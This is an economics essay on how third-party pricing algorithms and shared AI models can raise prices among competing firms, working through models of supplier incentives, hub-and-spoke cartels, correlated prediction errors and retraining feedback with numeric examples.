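Suppose the supplier advises both firms to charge 6, which would raise their combined profit by 8. The supplier can't collect any of this gain by charging for the advice, because firm 1 would earn more by declining it. If firm 1 declines while its rival still charges 6, it can charge 4.5 and earn 40.5. Following the advice would earn it 36 minus the fee, so it would decline even if the advice were free.

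The same thing happens at any price above 4. If the advice is p, a client that follows it earns p(12 − p). A client that declines and picks its own best price earns 2(3 + p/4)². The first amount minus the second is

−(9/8) × (p − 4)²

which is never above zero, and reaches zero only at p = 4. There the advice is worthless too, since the firm could have worked out 4 by itself. To collect a fee, the supplier has to bring something the client lacks, such as better knowledge of demand. And what a firm will pay depends on how much worse off it would be without the tool, not on how much it earns with it.

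Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, build a full model on this logic. Many firms sell similar products in many submarkets, like letting companies with buildings in many neighbourhoods. Demand is strong in some submarkets and weak in others. The firms know the overall mix, but only the supplier knows which submarkets are which. The supplier designs a rule that gives a price for each level of demand, and sets a fee for using it. Firms that choose to subscribe get a recommended price for each submarket, which they can override, while the rest must charge the same price everywhere.

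To see what the supplier does, suppose the sales formula starts from 9 in half of the submarkets and from 15 in the other half, so the average is still 12. Any firm can subscribe to the tool, and a firm without it charges 4 in every submarket. Assume for now that subscribers always follow the tool's recommendations.

| Pricing rule | Price where demand is weak | Price where demand is strong | A subscriber earns | A firm that declines earns | Highest possible fee |
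| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule firms would each design if they could see demand | 3 | 5 | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| The rule that earns the supplier most | 2.5 | 5.5 | 34.25 | 32 | 2.25 |
| The rule that earns all subscribers most | 4.5 | 7.5 | 38.25 | 40.5 | Below zero |

The supplier picks the middle rule, whose average price is 4, the competitive level. Raising that average would help subscribers, but a firm that didn't subscribe would gain even more because it could undercut everyone else. Subscribing would then be worth less, and the supplier would have to lower its fee.

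The supplier does gain by making prices respond more strongly to demand. When rivals charge more in a submarket where demand is strong, each firm earns more by charging more there too, and a supplier that designs the pricing rule for all of them takes this into account. A firm that declines to use the model can't exploit this pattern because it doesn't know where demand is strong. Under the resulting rule, prices respond to demand as strongly as a monopolist's would, but the average price is the same as in a competitive market.

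Subscribers can gain by departing from the tool's recommended prices. In a strong submarket the tool recommends 5.5, from which a subscriber can infer that demand is strong, but its own best price there is about 5.13. In a weak submarket the tool recommends 2.5, but the subscriber would rather charge about 2.88. Departing from both recommendations gains it about 0.28 per round. Harrington and Ortner let the supplier respond by refusing ever to serve that firm again. This threat is credible because each firm is so small that losing it barely affects the supplier.

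If firms care only about the current round, the threat does not affect them, and the supplier's best option is to recommend 3 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can recommend about 2.56 and 5.44 and charge a fee of 2.22, leaving each subscriber a surplus of about 0.02. Responsiveness, the fee and the subscriber's surplus all rise with the adoption rate, the share of firms that use the tool, so the supplier and its subscribers both want more firms to join.

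Customers buy more where demand is strong, so the average price per unit sold rises from 4 without the tool to 4.28 under the supplier's rule. It would be 4.25 if each firm had designed its own rule, so in this example nearly all of the increase comes from knowing demand better and very little from sharing a supplier.

The paper discloses that a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed the work. A finding of no markup is useful to such a defendant, so independent results matter. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, also concludes that information sharing makes prices more responsive to demand, and more correlated across sellers, when a common third party designs the algorithms than when firms design their own. That supports the finding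 about responsiveness but not the finding of no markup.

Harrington writes in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a third party may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level, even without its clients' support or knowledge.

### What happens when a client walks away

The zero markup depends on the assumption that when a firm declines the tool, its rivals don't change their prices. That is why a firm that declines earns 40.5 when all the others follow the joint-profit rule.

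The outcome can change when rivals' prices can react. *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985) studies rival manufacturers that sell through one agent. Each manufacturer sets its own terms with the agent and makes no deal with the others, but they can still reach the joint monopoly outcome.

The running example shows why. Suppose each firm hands its product to the agent for a fixed payment, and the agent keeps the takings. The agent takes in 72 if it charges 6 for both products and 64 if it charges 4, so it charges 6. If firm 1 took its product back, the agent would compete against it with firm 2's product, both prices would fall to 4, and firm 1 would earn 32. Firm 1 therefore prefers any payment above 32. The same is true of firm 2, so the agent and the two firms can divide the extra 8 that the higher price brings in.

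The answer therefore depends heavily on whether a firm that declines the shared service earns 40.5 or 32. Harrington and Ortner consider a supplier that punishes one disobedient firm by changing the rule for everybody, but they set this aside as unrealistic because the supplier would hurt itself over a single small client. That seems right when the clients are hundreds of landlords. It's less convincing for a town with three petrol stations whose software reprices several times a day in response to the others' prices. A station that cancelled its subscription might see its rivals' prices drop within the hour.

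### Suppliers that work for their clients jointly

Other economic models assume from the start that the supplier wants to maximize its clients' combined profit. In what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a shared supplier or customer (the hub) instead of talking to one another.

A manufacturer usually wants shops to sell its goods cheaply, because it then sells more. So it isn't obvious why a supplier would agree to be the hub of a conspiracy among its customers to keep prices high. *Analyzing Economic Incentives in Hub and Spoke Conspiracies* (Saravia and Gilbert, 2026) examines why suppliers help with such conspiracies, apparently against their own interest. The supplier of a pricing tool is in a different position, because it sells help with setting prices.

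Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, argues that a data analytics company makes a better hub than a manufacturer. A cartel has to agree on prices, detect cheating and punish it. A manufacturer can print a suggested retail price, while an analytics company can adjust prices for each market segment and as demand changes. An analytics company also receives its clients' price data as part of the service, so it can monitor compliance almost perfectly, and it can cut off a client that cheats.

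He distinguishes three ways harm can arise. The supplier and its clients can agree to fix prices, they can agree to exchange information in a way that weakens competition, or the supplier can cause the harm on its own, without the clients asking for it or knowing. In the model with no markup, the supplier and its clients act independently. The hub-and-spoke models concern agreements to fix prices.

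They give very different prices. In *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington finds that the supplier's genuine usefulness makes collusion more profitable and the markup larger. Suppose the supplier gives its tool away and wants the highest joint profit that still leaves each firm willing to adopt. With demand at 9 or 15, the ability to tailor prices is worth 2.25 to each client. The supplier can therefore add a markup until undercutting is worth 2.25 as well:

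(9/8) × markup² = 2.25

The markup is about 1.41, and the average price is 5.41 where it would otherwise be 4. If demand varies less, between 10 and 14, tailoring is worth only 1 and the average price comes to about 4.94. If demand doesn't vary, the tool is useless and the price stays at 4. (All this assumes that clients who adopt the tool carry out its recommendations.)

This is awkward for competition authorities because the company that could sustain the largest markup is one with an excellent tool, which also gives it an innocent explanation for its fees. A company that is paid to recommend prices to rivals despite knowing nothing special about the market immediately looks suspicious.

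Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, show how such a supplier could use its knowledge of demand to keep clients from undercutting each other. Their firms sell identical products, so the one with the lowest price gets every customer, and only the supplier can see whether demand is high. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, because the firm that does it wins more sales. To prevent this, the supplier should report low demand levels exactly but not reveal which of the high levels has occurred.

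Suppose two firms have no costs and face demand of either 6 − p or 10 − p at price p, with equal probability in each round. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high, for joint profits of 9 and 25. Suppose also that the firms are fairly impatient, with a discount factor of 0.55. If the supplier reveals demand, a firm that undercuts the price of 5 in a high-demand round earns nearly 25, instead of 12.5 from sharing the market. It loses its share of later profits, but that is worth only about 10.4 today, so it cheats. The firms can prevent this only by charging less when demand is high, and their joint profit then averages about 11.6 per round. If the supplier reveals nothing, they charge 4 in every round, neither gains by cheating, and joint profit averages 16.

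The supplier can do better still by reporting low demand in only about two-thirds of the rounds when demand is low, and high demand in all other rounds. Joint profit then averages about 16.5. After a report of high demand, the firms charge about 4.5. When demand is actually low, that is well above even the monopoly price.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the supplier should reveal everything it knows about demand when products are differentiated and demand is a straight line, as in the running example. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) simulates the market with identical products, using pricing programs that learn by trial and error. As predicted, blurring high demand could still earn the firms more than full disclosure. Contrary to the prediction, patient programs earned more when they knew nothing about demand than when they knew everything, and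 the reverse was true for impatient programs. A rule that bans suppliers from sharing demand information might therefore help firms with patient software keep prices high.

The two groups of models differ mainly in what they assume the supplier wants. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that a company selling licences may care about the gap in profit between subscribers and everyone else, rather than about subscribers' profit itself. They still think it is reasonable to model RealPage, which recommends rents to competing American landlords, as maximising joint profit. They cite the US government's complaint, according to which RealPage often tells clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". A sales slogan is weak evidence of what a program maximises. Prices would be better evidence, and Harrington has proposed a test that compares them at different adoption rates.

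### Taking a share

A supplier has a plain reason to want high joint profits if it takes a cut of them. The profit weight k shows how strong the effect could be. Let the supplier hold a share s in both clients, and let d be its share of the say over each client's price. Each client's other owners hold the rest and have no interest in the rival. The formula used for common shareholders becomes

k = ds / (ds + (1 − d)(1 − s))

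With a 10% share and half the say, k is 0.1 and the price rises from 4 to about 4.14. With the same share and 90% of the say, k is 0.5 and the price is 4.8. If clients carry out every recommendation without thinking, the supplier has all of the say, so k is 1 and the price is 6 for any share above zero. If the supplier then has no share, the formula is zero divided by zero, and the theory doesn't predict what the supplier will recommend.

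RealPage's influence over its customers' rents appears large but incomplete. According to the government's complaint against RealPage, which Harrington and Ortner quote, the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40% to 50%, counting only rents within 1% of the recommendation. More than 85% of rents were within 5% of it. Some of those landlords would have picked a similar rent anyway, so the figures don't translate directly into d. Harrington and Ortner also point out that no theory yet explains why firms follow some recommendations and override others.

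A stake in just one client can matter too. If the supplier owns 10% of firm 1 and nothing of firm 2, it has no reason to favour firm 2 when advising firm 1, but it gains when firm 2 charges more, because customers move to firm 1. If the supplier has half the say over prices at both firms, firm 2's profit weight on firm 1 is 0.1. Firm 2 may not know that its adviser owns part of its rival.

A share of revenue works differently from a share of profit once clients have costs. Suppose each unit costs 3 to make. The competitive price is then 6, which also maximises joint revenue, while the price that maximises joint profit is 7.5. A supplier paid out of revenue wouldn't want any price increase. If costs were higher, it would want prices below the competitive level.

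Online marketplaces are the most familiar case, since many take a cut of each sale and also suggest prices to sellers. In Hickok's (2024) model, from *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design*, such a platform does best by telling sellers everything it knows about demand, rather than by using its suggestions to push prices down towards the revenue-maximising level. This is also the best outcome for the sellers and the worst for their customers. When he simulated sellers that use learning algorithms, accurate suggestions lowered consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, by 31%, without the platform having to recommend collusion.

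Some AI suppliers do own stakes in their customers, but the owners are mostly companies that sell chips and computing power, and the customers are companies that develop models. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes these stakes as large, growing and non-controlling, and as a hedge for technology companies that also build their own AI. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Amazon, Anthropic's biggest supplier of computing power, committed another $25 billion of equity to it in April 2026. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes a deal in which OpenAI will buy Nvidia's chips in return for investment.

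Such a stake can matter even without control of the developer. A cloud company that sets the price of its own models and also owns 15% of a rival developer puts a weight of 0.15 on that developer's profit when it makes its own decisions. This could weaken competition between models. Two shops that use those models might pay more for them, but the stakes give nobody a reason to weaken competition between the shops.

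A model supplier comes closest to holding a share in ordinary client firms when they pay it by results. Private equity firms, which buy companies to run them more profitably, have launched joint ventures with AI developers to build custom tools for businesses. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that these ventures are still working out how to charge. A venture paid for lowering its clients' costs has no reason to want their prices to be high, but one paid out of their profit margins would if it served several rivals and had a say in what they charged.

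### Selling tokens

Most model developers charge for use, which looks like the contract most likely to raise prices. Suppose the supplier charges 3 for every unit that a client sells. Each client treats this as a cost and the price becomes

p = 4 + (2/3) × 3 = 6

The market price is the monopoly price and no client has an incentive to undercut it, even though nobody has recommended anything. The supplier collects 36 and each client keeps 18.

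The clients earned 32 each before, so they will accept this only if they can't do without the supplier or if it compensates them. The supplier could pay each of them 14, on condition that both sign, and keep 8. If firm 1 could refuse while firm 2 still paid the charge, firm 1 would earn about 38.7, and paying both firms enough to accept would cost the supplier more than it collects.

A charge per token rarely works like a charge per unit sold. A shop that uses a model to set its price every morning pays the same whether it sells 8 drills or 800, so the bill doesn't affect its most profitable price. The bill is also small. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of sales data and a 1,000-token reply would cost 15 cents.

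The price list is also the same for a hardware shop and a hospital. To raise prices among hardware shops, the developer would have to charge them more than its other customers. Large customers negotiate discounts, so some tailoring is possible, but a discount for heavy use isn't based on which customers compete with each other.

Customers can also switch to another supplier. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts with customers that had used up their prepaid tokens, which gave OpenAI an opening. Anthropic has also cancelled a planned price rise for a cheaper model, according to AllMind. Morningstar notes that Nvidia can offer capable open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell chips, and that could push prices down further. Companies are already worried about their AI bills, according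 to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A developer under these pressures can't easily add a charge large enough to affect its clients' prices.

The exception is a client whose product is itself a model. The legal assistants sold by Harvey and Thomson Reuters both run on fine-tuned OpenAI models, and every question a lawyer asks generates a charge. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this situation with one developer that charges two rivals for fine-tuning and for each unit of use. When the rivals compete harder on quality, both buy more fine-tuning to keep up, which raises the developer's profit and lowers theirs. Stronger price competition can lower the developer's profit, because firms with thin margins spend less on quality, but under some conditions everyone gains.

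A developer paid by usage may want its clients to compete harder, at least on quality, because firms that no longer fear their rivals have less reason to spend heavily on AI. The kind of softer competition that Antón and colleagues attribute to common owners, where comfortable managers put in less effort, would hurt its sales.

### From pricing tools to general-purpose models

The contrast with shareholders holds up well for suppliers of specialised pricing tools. They can directly influence their clients' prices, and their motive to reduce competition depends on the contract. The maker of a general-purpose model has less direct influence over its customers' prices and a weaker motive to reduce competition.

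In Harrington and Ortner's analysis, the supplier chooses the pricing rule, knows more about demand than its clients, sees whether they follow the rule and can cut off their access. A hardware shop that asks Claude or GPT for a price writes its own instructions, supplies its own sales figures and decides whether to aim for profit, market share or clearing old stock. The developer doesn't see the price the shop charges, and a shop that loses access can switch to another model the same day. Harrington and Ortner leave competition between suppliers to future research, but suppliers of general-purpose models normally do compete.

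The extra responsiveness in their model also comes from designing one rule for a whole group of subscribers. An AI model given only one shop's figures and told to maximise only that shop's profit has no such group to design for. If it reasons correctly in the example, it arrives at prices of 3 and 5, as the shop's own analyst would with the same information.

A developer could in principle train its model to favour higher prices everywhere. It would gain very little, because pricing advice brings in cents, and it would risk the trust of the businesses that provide most of its income. InterCapital puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in late May 2026, about 85% of it from business customers. Many of those customers also buy from one another. A builder may use the same model to negotiate with the hardware shop, and a price rise that helps the shop costs the builder money.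 A developer with clients on both sides of a sale is a bit like a shareholder who owns the whole market, including suppliers and buyers.

Vendors that build pricing assistants on another company's model deserve more attention. Such a vendor can choose the assistant's objective, pool its clients' data, see the prices they set and charge a share of the proceeds. The theory of pricing tools fits the vendor far better than it fits the model's developer, and two vendors with different incentives can use the same model. If prices rise among shops that simply ask a general-purpose model what to charge, the developer's financial interest is an unlikely explanation, and the way the model reasons about rivals is a more likely one.

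## How a shared model can raise prices without anyone intending it

A supplier that doesn't care what its clients charge can still push their prices up. The clients may all make the same mistakes, or the supplier may retrain its model on their results, so that it comes to recommend high prices because they are profitable. Jo and colleagues built a formal model of shared mistakes, in which two firms use imperfect predictions to decide who gets a discount. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models retraining, with one AI model that advises both sellers and is retrained on their earnings. Neither case involves firms agreeing on prices or punishing a rival for cutting them.

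### Who gets a discount

In Jo and colleagues' model, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each firm can offer each buyer a high price H or a discounted price L. Every buyer would pay L, and a share h of buyers would also pay H. A firm can't see whether a buyer would pay H, so it relies on a prediction that is right with probability a. It charges H to buyers it expects to pay H and offers L to the rest.

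A buyer who gets the same price from both firms picks one at random. A buyer who would pay H and gets two different prices pays the higher one with probability m, perhaps because they opened only one of two ride-hailing apps. If m is 0, buyers always find the discount. If m is 0.5, they ignore price. The firms' profits from one buyer are as follows.

| Offers | Buyer who would pay H | Buyer who would pay only L |
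| --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | H/2 to each firm | No sale |
| One high, one low | mH to the high-price firm, (1 − m)L to the other | L to the low-price firm |
| Both low | L/2 to each firm | L/2 to each firm |

Suppose the predictions are right 80% of the time, and consider a buyer who would pay H. If the firms' errors are independent, both firms recognise this buyer 64% of the time, so the buyer gets at least one discount the other 36% of the time. If the firms use the same model, either both recognise the buyer or neither does, and the buyer gets a discount only 20% of the time.

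Buyers who would pay only L lose too, because they go without the product when both firms wrongly charge them H. This happens 20% of the time with a shared model, compared with 4% when the firms' errors are independent.

To see what the firms gain, let L be 1, H be 2, h be 0.75 and m be 0.2.

| | Independent errors | Same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price paid by buyers who would pay H | 1.70 | 1.80 |
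| Share of the other buyers who can buy | 96% | 80% |
| Each firm's profit per buyer | 0.759 | 0.775 |

Jo and colleagues prove that buyers are always worse off when errors are more correlated, as long as both firms keep following their predictions. A buyer needs only one low offer, and two independent models give two chances of getting one. A shared model removes mistaken discounts as well as the correct ones that would have made up for a rival's mistake. This is why the result differs from the earlier example of two firms that misjudge total demand, where a shared error could lower prices as easily as raise them.

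Better accuracy doesn't necessarily make up for this. If the shared model were right 90% of the time, buyers who would pay H would get a discount 10% of the time, and 90% of the others could buy. Both figures would be higher with two independent models that were right only 80% of the time.

### When firms prefer to make the same mistakes

Firms don't always gain from sharing a model. A firm that charges H wants its rival to charge H too, so matching predictions help it. But matching predictions hurt a firm that offers L, because it wins more sales when its rival charges H.

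Switching from independent models to a shared one replaces some rounds in which the two offers differ with rounds in which they match. For buyers who would pay H, each such replacement raises the two firms' combined profit by (H − L)(1/2 − m) on average. For the others, it lowers the combined profit by L/2 on average. The firms split both amounts equally, so sharing pays for each of them when

h(H − L)(1/2 − m) > (1 − h)L/2

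Writing R for H/L, this becomes

m < (Rh − 1) / (2h(R − 1))

With R = 2 and h = 0.75, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, so firms prefer to share a model if fewer than a third of willing buyers miss the discount when the firms' prices differ. Firms gain most from correlated errors when buyers shop around most, because being the only firm to charge H is then risky, and a shared model removes most of that risk.

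The threshold doesn't depend on accuracy. Accuracy only affects the size of the firms' gain or loss, which is largest when predictions are poor and zero when they are perfect.

Sharing a model can also make high prices stable where they otherwise wouldn't be. In the example with 80% accuracy, suppose m falls to 0.1. A firm with independent predictions would now do better by ignoring them and offering everyone the discount, but if the firms share a model, each still does best by following it.

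A firm may even turn down a more accurate model. Suppose again that m = 0.2, and that each firm could replace the shared model, which is right 80% of the time, with one of its own that is right 82% of the time. If only firm 1 switches, its profit per buyer falls from 0.775 to 0.764. If both switch, each earns 0.770. Profit falls in both cases because the extra accuracy is worth less than the certainty that the rival will charge the same price.

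Both firms using their own models is also stable, because a firm that went back to the 80% model alone would earn only 0.765. Jo and colleagues therefore suggest that a firm could publicly adopt a worse model to invite its rival to do the same.

The paper also gives a more extreme case, in which H is three times L and m is 0.1. In this case, firms would rather share a model that is right 60% of the time than have independent ones that are right 72% of the time, though the paper's payoffs put the break-even point slightly lower, at about 71%. The case is less striking than it looks because, with a model that poor, both firms could also charge everyone H, which is stable too and earns each of them 1.125 per buyer instead of 0.90.

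Jo and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real prediction software. They used US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, as a stand-in for who would pay the high price. Each firm chose between a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a simpler logistic regression. The random forests were more accurate, but the regressions made more similar errors. When buyers were price-sensitive and H was large relative to L, it was stable for both firms to choose the regression, and they earned more by doing so.

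In another test, one firm had data from Texas and the other from Florida, and both could add Californian data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. With R = 6 and m = 0.1, the only stable outcome was for one firm to take 90% of its training data from the flawed Californian set and the other 70%. A ratio of 6 does not require extreme prices, because H and L are profits per sale. For example, a shop that pays 9 for an item and sells it at 15 or 10 has that ratio.

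These tests show that the effect can occur without anyone adding a correlation by hand. They don't show that it is common, because Jo and colleagues chose the two prices, the buyers' behaviour and the quality of the software. The theory also focuses on the outcome in which both firms follow their predictions. In the worked example, it is just as stable for both firms to offer everyone the discount, and the theory doesn't explain why they would end up at one outcome rather than the other.

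In practice, the effect is also limited because identical models make identical predictions only if they get the same information about a buyer. Two shops that use the same language model but have different purchase records will often classify the same customer differently.

### One adviser that learns from both sellers

Cao and Hu first posted their paper in January 2026 as *LLM Collusion*, renamed it *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* in March, and gave it its current title in June. The June version drops "collusion" from its summary and covers shared AI models in general. It also emphasizes that using several suppliers, adding randomness or following the advice less often pushes prices back towards the competitive level. All three versions include the main result, a threshold above which high prices can last.

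Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. If both choose low, each earns 2. If both choose high, each earns 2r, where r is between 1 and 2. If they choose differently, the low-price seller earns 2 + r and the high-price seller earns r. With r = 1.5:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging low, whatever its rival does. In a single round, the competitive outcome is that both charge low, although each would earn more if they both charged high.

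Both sellers ask the same AI model what to charge and do what it recommends. In each round the model leans towards high prices with probability t, its tendency, and otherwise towards low prices. This lean is the same for both sellers. Each recommendation then matches the lean with probability f, the output fidelity, and the mismatches are independent. At f = 1 the sellers always get the same recommendation. At f = 0.5 the recommendations are coin flips. (Jo and colleagues write θ and ρ for h and the correlation of errors, while Cao and Hu use the same two letters for t and f.)

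After several rounds, the supplier compares sellers' earnings after high recommendations with their earnings after low ones. Retraining raises t if sellers earned more after high recommendations and lowers it if they earned more after low ones. Cao and Hu use inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical correction, to give rare recommendations as much weight as common ones.

Let g be the share of all recommendations that are high:

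g = tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)

In a share f(1 − f) of rounds, seller 1 gets a high recommendation and seller 2 a low one, and the reverse happens equally often. So a seller with a high recommendation faces a low-price rival f(1 − f)/g of the time, and each time loses r compared with the 2r it would otherwise earn. Its average profit is

2r − r × f(1 − f)/g

A seller with a low recommendation earns 2 if its rival also charges low and r more if its rival charges high, which averages

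2 + r × f(1 − f)/(1 − g)

The difference between the two decides which way t moves:

2(r − 1) − r × f(1 − f) / (g(1 − g))

The first term is the gain from both charging high. The second is the cost of the rounds in which only one seller does, and it is smallest when g(1 − g) is at its largest, which is 1/4. High recommendations can therefore look better at some value of t only if

f(1 − f) < (r − 1) / (2r)

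Solving this for f gives the critical fidelity:

(1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

At r = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. If the firms gain little from both charging the high price, as at r = 1.1, it rises to 0.95. For the two firms whose competitive price is 4, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.79 if they choose between 4 and 5, and about 0.89 if they choose between 4 and 6. The second threshold is higher because undercutting a price of 6 hurts the rival more.

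What happens above the threshold depends on where t starts. The table shows the outcomes for r = 1.5.

| Fidelity f | Starting tendency needed for high prices to last | Where t then settles | Share of high recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | None is enough | 0 | 25% |
| 0.80 | Above 0.33 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.85 | Above 0.15 | 0.85 | 74% |
| 0.90 | Above 0.08 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 1.00 | Any above 0 | 1 | 100% |

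At a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts out leaning towards high prices in one round in ten ends up doing so in more than nine in ten. The sellers earn an average of 2.84 per round, which is 84% of the way from the competitive profit of 2 to the joint maximum of 3.

The tendency t stops rising at 0.92 because almost every seller then charges the high price, and the rare seller that gets a low recommendation earns 3.5. That makes low recommendations look good and pulls t back down. Similarly, when t is close to zero, it falls further because the rare seller that gets a high recommendation almost always meets a low-price rival and does poorly.

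The outcome is softer competition without tacit collusion, because the sellers don't expect any response to a price cut. Cao and Hu describe it as resembling tacit collusion, and the prices do look similar to an outsider, who would see high prices with occasional cuts.

### Low randomness and rare retraining

A firm that uses a language model for pricing will usually lower its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word or number, because the firm wants consistent answers and may have to explain its prices. In the theoretical model, a lower temperature raises f, so two sellers who each make this sensible choice can together move the market from below the threshold to above it.

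The link between temperature and f is looser than this suggests. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compared several ways of setting up language models as sellers. Some set-ups, in which the model used a summary of past rounds to produce a range of prices with probabilities, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. Another could settle on higher prices. Whether the model gave one price or a range didn't fully explain the difference, and results also depended on the opponent.

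A shared lean has to come from something both sellers' requests contain, such as the same news about demand. Each request to a language model gets its own random draw, so nothing in the software makes the model lean high for both sellers on Monday and low for both on Tuesday. If the model recommended a high price with some fixed probability in every request, the two recommendations would be independent, and low ones would always earn more. At zero temperature, sellers with identical prompts would get nearly identical answers, but few rivals write identical prompts.

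Infrequent retraining matters because it averages out luck over hundreds of rounds. When the supplier retrains after every round, one unlucky round can move t a long way, and several in a row can push it below the level from which high prices can recover. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, with r = 1.5, f = 0.85 and t starting at 0.5.

| Rounds between retrainings | Runs that ended with high prices |
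| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 20 |
| 4 | 14 of 20 |
| 16 | 19 of 20 |
| 64 | 20 of 20 |

They argue that batches are large in practice because developers update their main models only every 6 to 12 months. But large batches make the outcome more predictable in both directions, so if t starts below the critical level, a return to low prices is almost certain.

Infrequent retraining also slows the feedback loop. With the step sizes in Cao and Hu's simulation, t takes about 10 retrainings to rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and about 50 to reach 0.8, or 5 and 25 years at two major updates a year. A supplier could take bigger steps, but the starting tendency probably matters more in practice than the feedback loop. Cao and Hu expect this tendency to be high because models learn from business writing that praises coordinated pricing. They cite an experiment in which models cooperated 98% of the time in a game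 framed as a real business situation, and 37% when the same game had an imaginary setting.

### Do sellers follow the advice?

In the discount model, following the prediction is in each firm's own interest under a wide range of conditions. In the retraining model, following a high recommendation is never in a seller's interest, because charging low always earns 2 − r more. The retraining model's result therefore depends on sellers following the recommendation even though a simple experiment would show that they could earn more.

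Cao and Hu reply that overriding a recommendation takes an analyst's time and disrupts automated systems, and that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to human judgment. They add that partial compliance is already in the model, since it works like a lower f. If a seller sometimes ignores the advice and then picks high or low at random, the effective fidelity is

0.5 + (f − 0.5) × share of recommendations followed

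With f = 0.9 and r = 1.5, sellers have to follow about 72% of recommendations for high prices to last. Real sellers may be above or below that threshold. RealPage's landlords fall below it if only near-exact matches count as following the advice, and above it if small departures also count. In a commentary on algorithmic price fixing, antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp notes that the hotels in the Gibson lawsuit over pricing software didn't have to follow the recommendations but mostly did.

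However, sellers don't override the advice at random. A seller that looks for profitable changes will override high recommendations much more often than low ones, so overrides undermine high prices more than the formula implies.

### Does retraining use clients' profits?

To update t, the supplier has to know what its clients charged and earned. Cao and Hu say that it gets this information through data-sharing policies, and that a supplier without profit figures could still learn something from which sellers keep taking its advice. But most of the policies they cite apply to consumers. Google's setting that allows training on Gemini conversations is on by default for adult users. In August 2025, Anthropic made sharing the default for consumer accounts, and it keeps the data for five years if the user consents.

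OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise in their contracts with business customers not to train on their content by default. When a firm uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI can't access the firm's data. As of July 2026, no public evidence contradicted these promises. But they are commercial choices, and the default used to be to train on such content, so a supplier could change its terms again.

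Developers may still be able to train on some firms' data. A firm can agree to share it, and xAI, which makes Grok, offers developers $150 a month in credits for doing so, with no way to leave the programme after joining. A shop owner who asks for pricing advice through a personal account is covered by consumer terms, which may also allow training. Even then, the developer of a general-purpose model would be training on millions of unrelated conversations, with no field recording profit and no reason to work out which shops compete with each other.

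The premise fits a vendor of pricing software much better. Such a vendor sees its clients' prices and sales, has good reason to train on them, and may promise clients that the tool improves as more of them join. Even if the vendor builds on a model whose developer promises not to train on business data, it can still pool its own clients' records unless its contracts with them forbid it. A vendor can also adjust its tool every week, which greatly speeds up the drift described above.

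### Telling a joint price rise from a lone one

The weakest part of the retraining model is the comparison the supplier makes. At t = 0.5 and f = 0.9, sellers earn an average of 2.73 after a high recommendation and 2.27 after a low one, so high seems better by 0.46. But sellers earn more after a high recommendation because their rivals usually got one too. If the rival's price is held fixed, a low price always earns 0.5 more than a high one.

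The supplier could see this in its data. At a fidelity of 0.9, the two sellers charge different prices in 18% of rounds, and Cao and Hu assume that the supplier sees both prices. If the supplier compared only rounds with the same rival price, it would lower t in every retraining, and prices would return to the competitive level at any fidelity below 1. At a fidelity of exactly 1, the sellers always charge the same price, so the comparison is impossible. Cao and Hu require only that the supplier's estimate be unbiased, but it is an unbiased estimate of the gap between two groups of sellers, not of the effect of one seller's price.

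A supplier may not make the more careful comparison. Suppose a vendor tests a new version of its tool by switching every client in a town to it and checking whether average profits rise. If the new version recommends higher prices, profits will rise, and the vendor will correctly conclude that its clients are better off. It may never check whether each client would gain by cutting its own price. Prices can rise this way without anyone at the vendor thinking about competition.

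Individual sellers can fall into the same trap without any shared software. In the running example, firm 1 sells 12 − 2p1 + p2 units. If the rival's price happens to move in step with its own, firm 1 sees sales fall by one unit for each increase of 1, and not by two. It concludes that customers aren't very sensitive to price, sets its price accordingly and ends up at 6, the monopoly price. If the rival's price moves by only half as much, both firms settle at 4.8. In general the price is

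12 / (3 − x)

where x is how much the rival's price moves with the firm's own. Common ownership gave the same formula with the profit weight k in place of x, so a misread correlation of this kind has the same effect on price as a shared shareholder with real control.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can rise above competitive levels, without anyone intending it, when sellers use simple estimates and ignore rivals' prices. The sellers experiment with prices independently, but their prices can begin to move together once they start using what they have learned. The paper finds the same result in simulations with different products and unequal costs.

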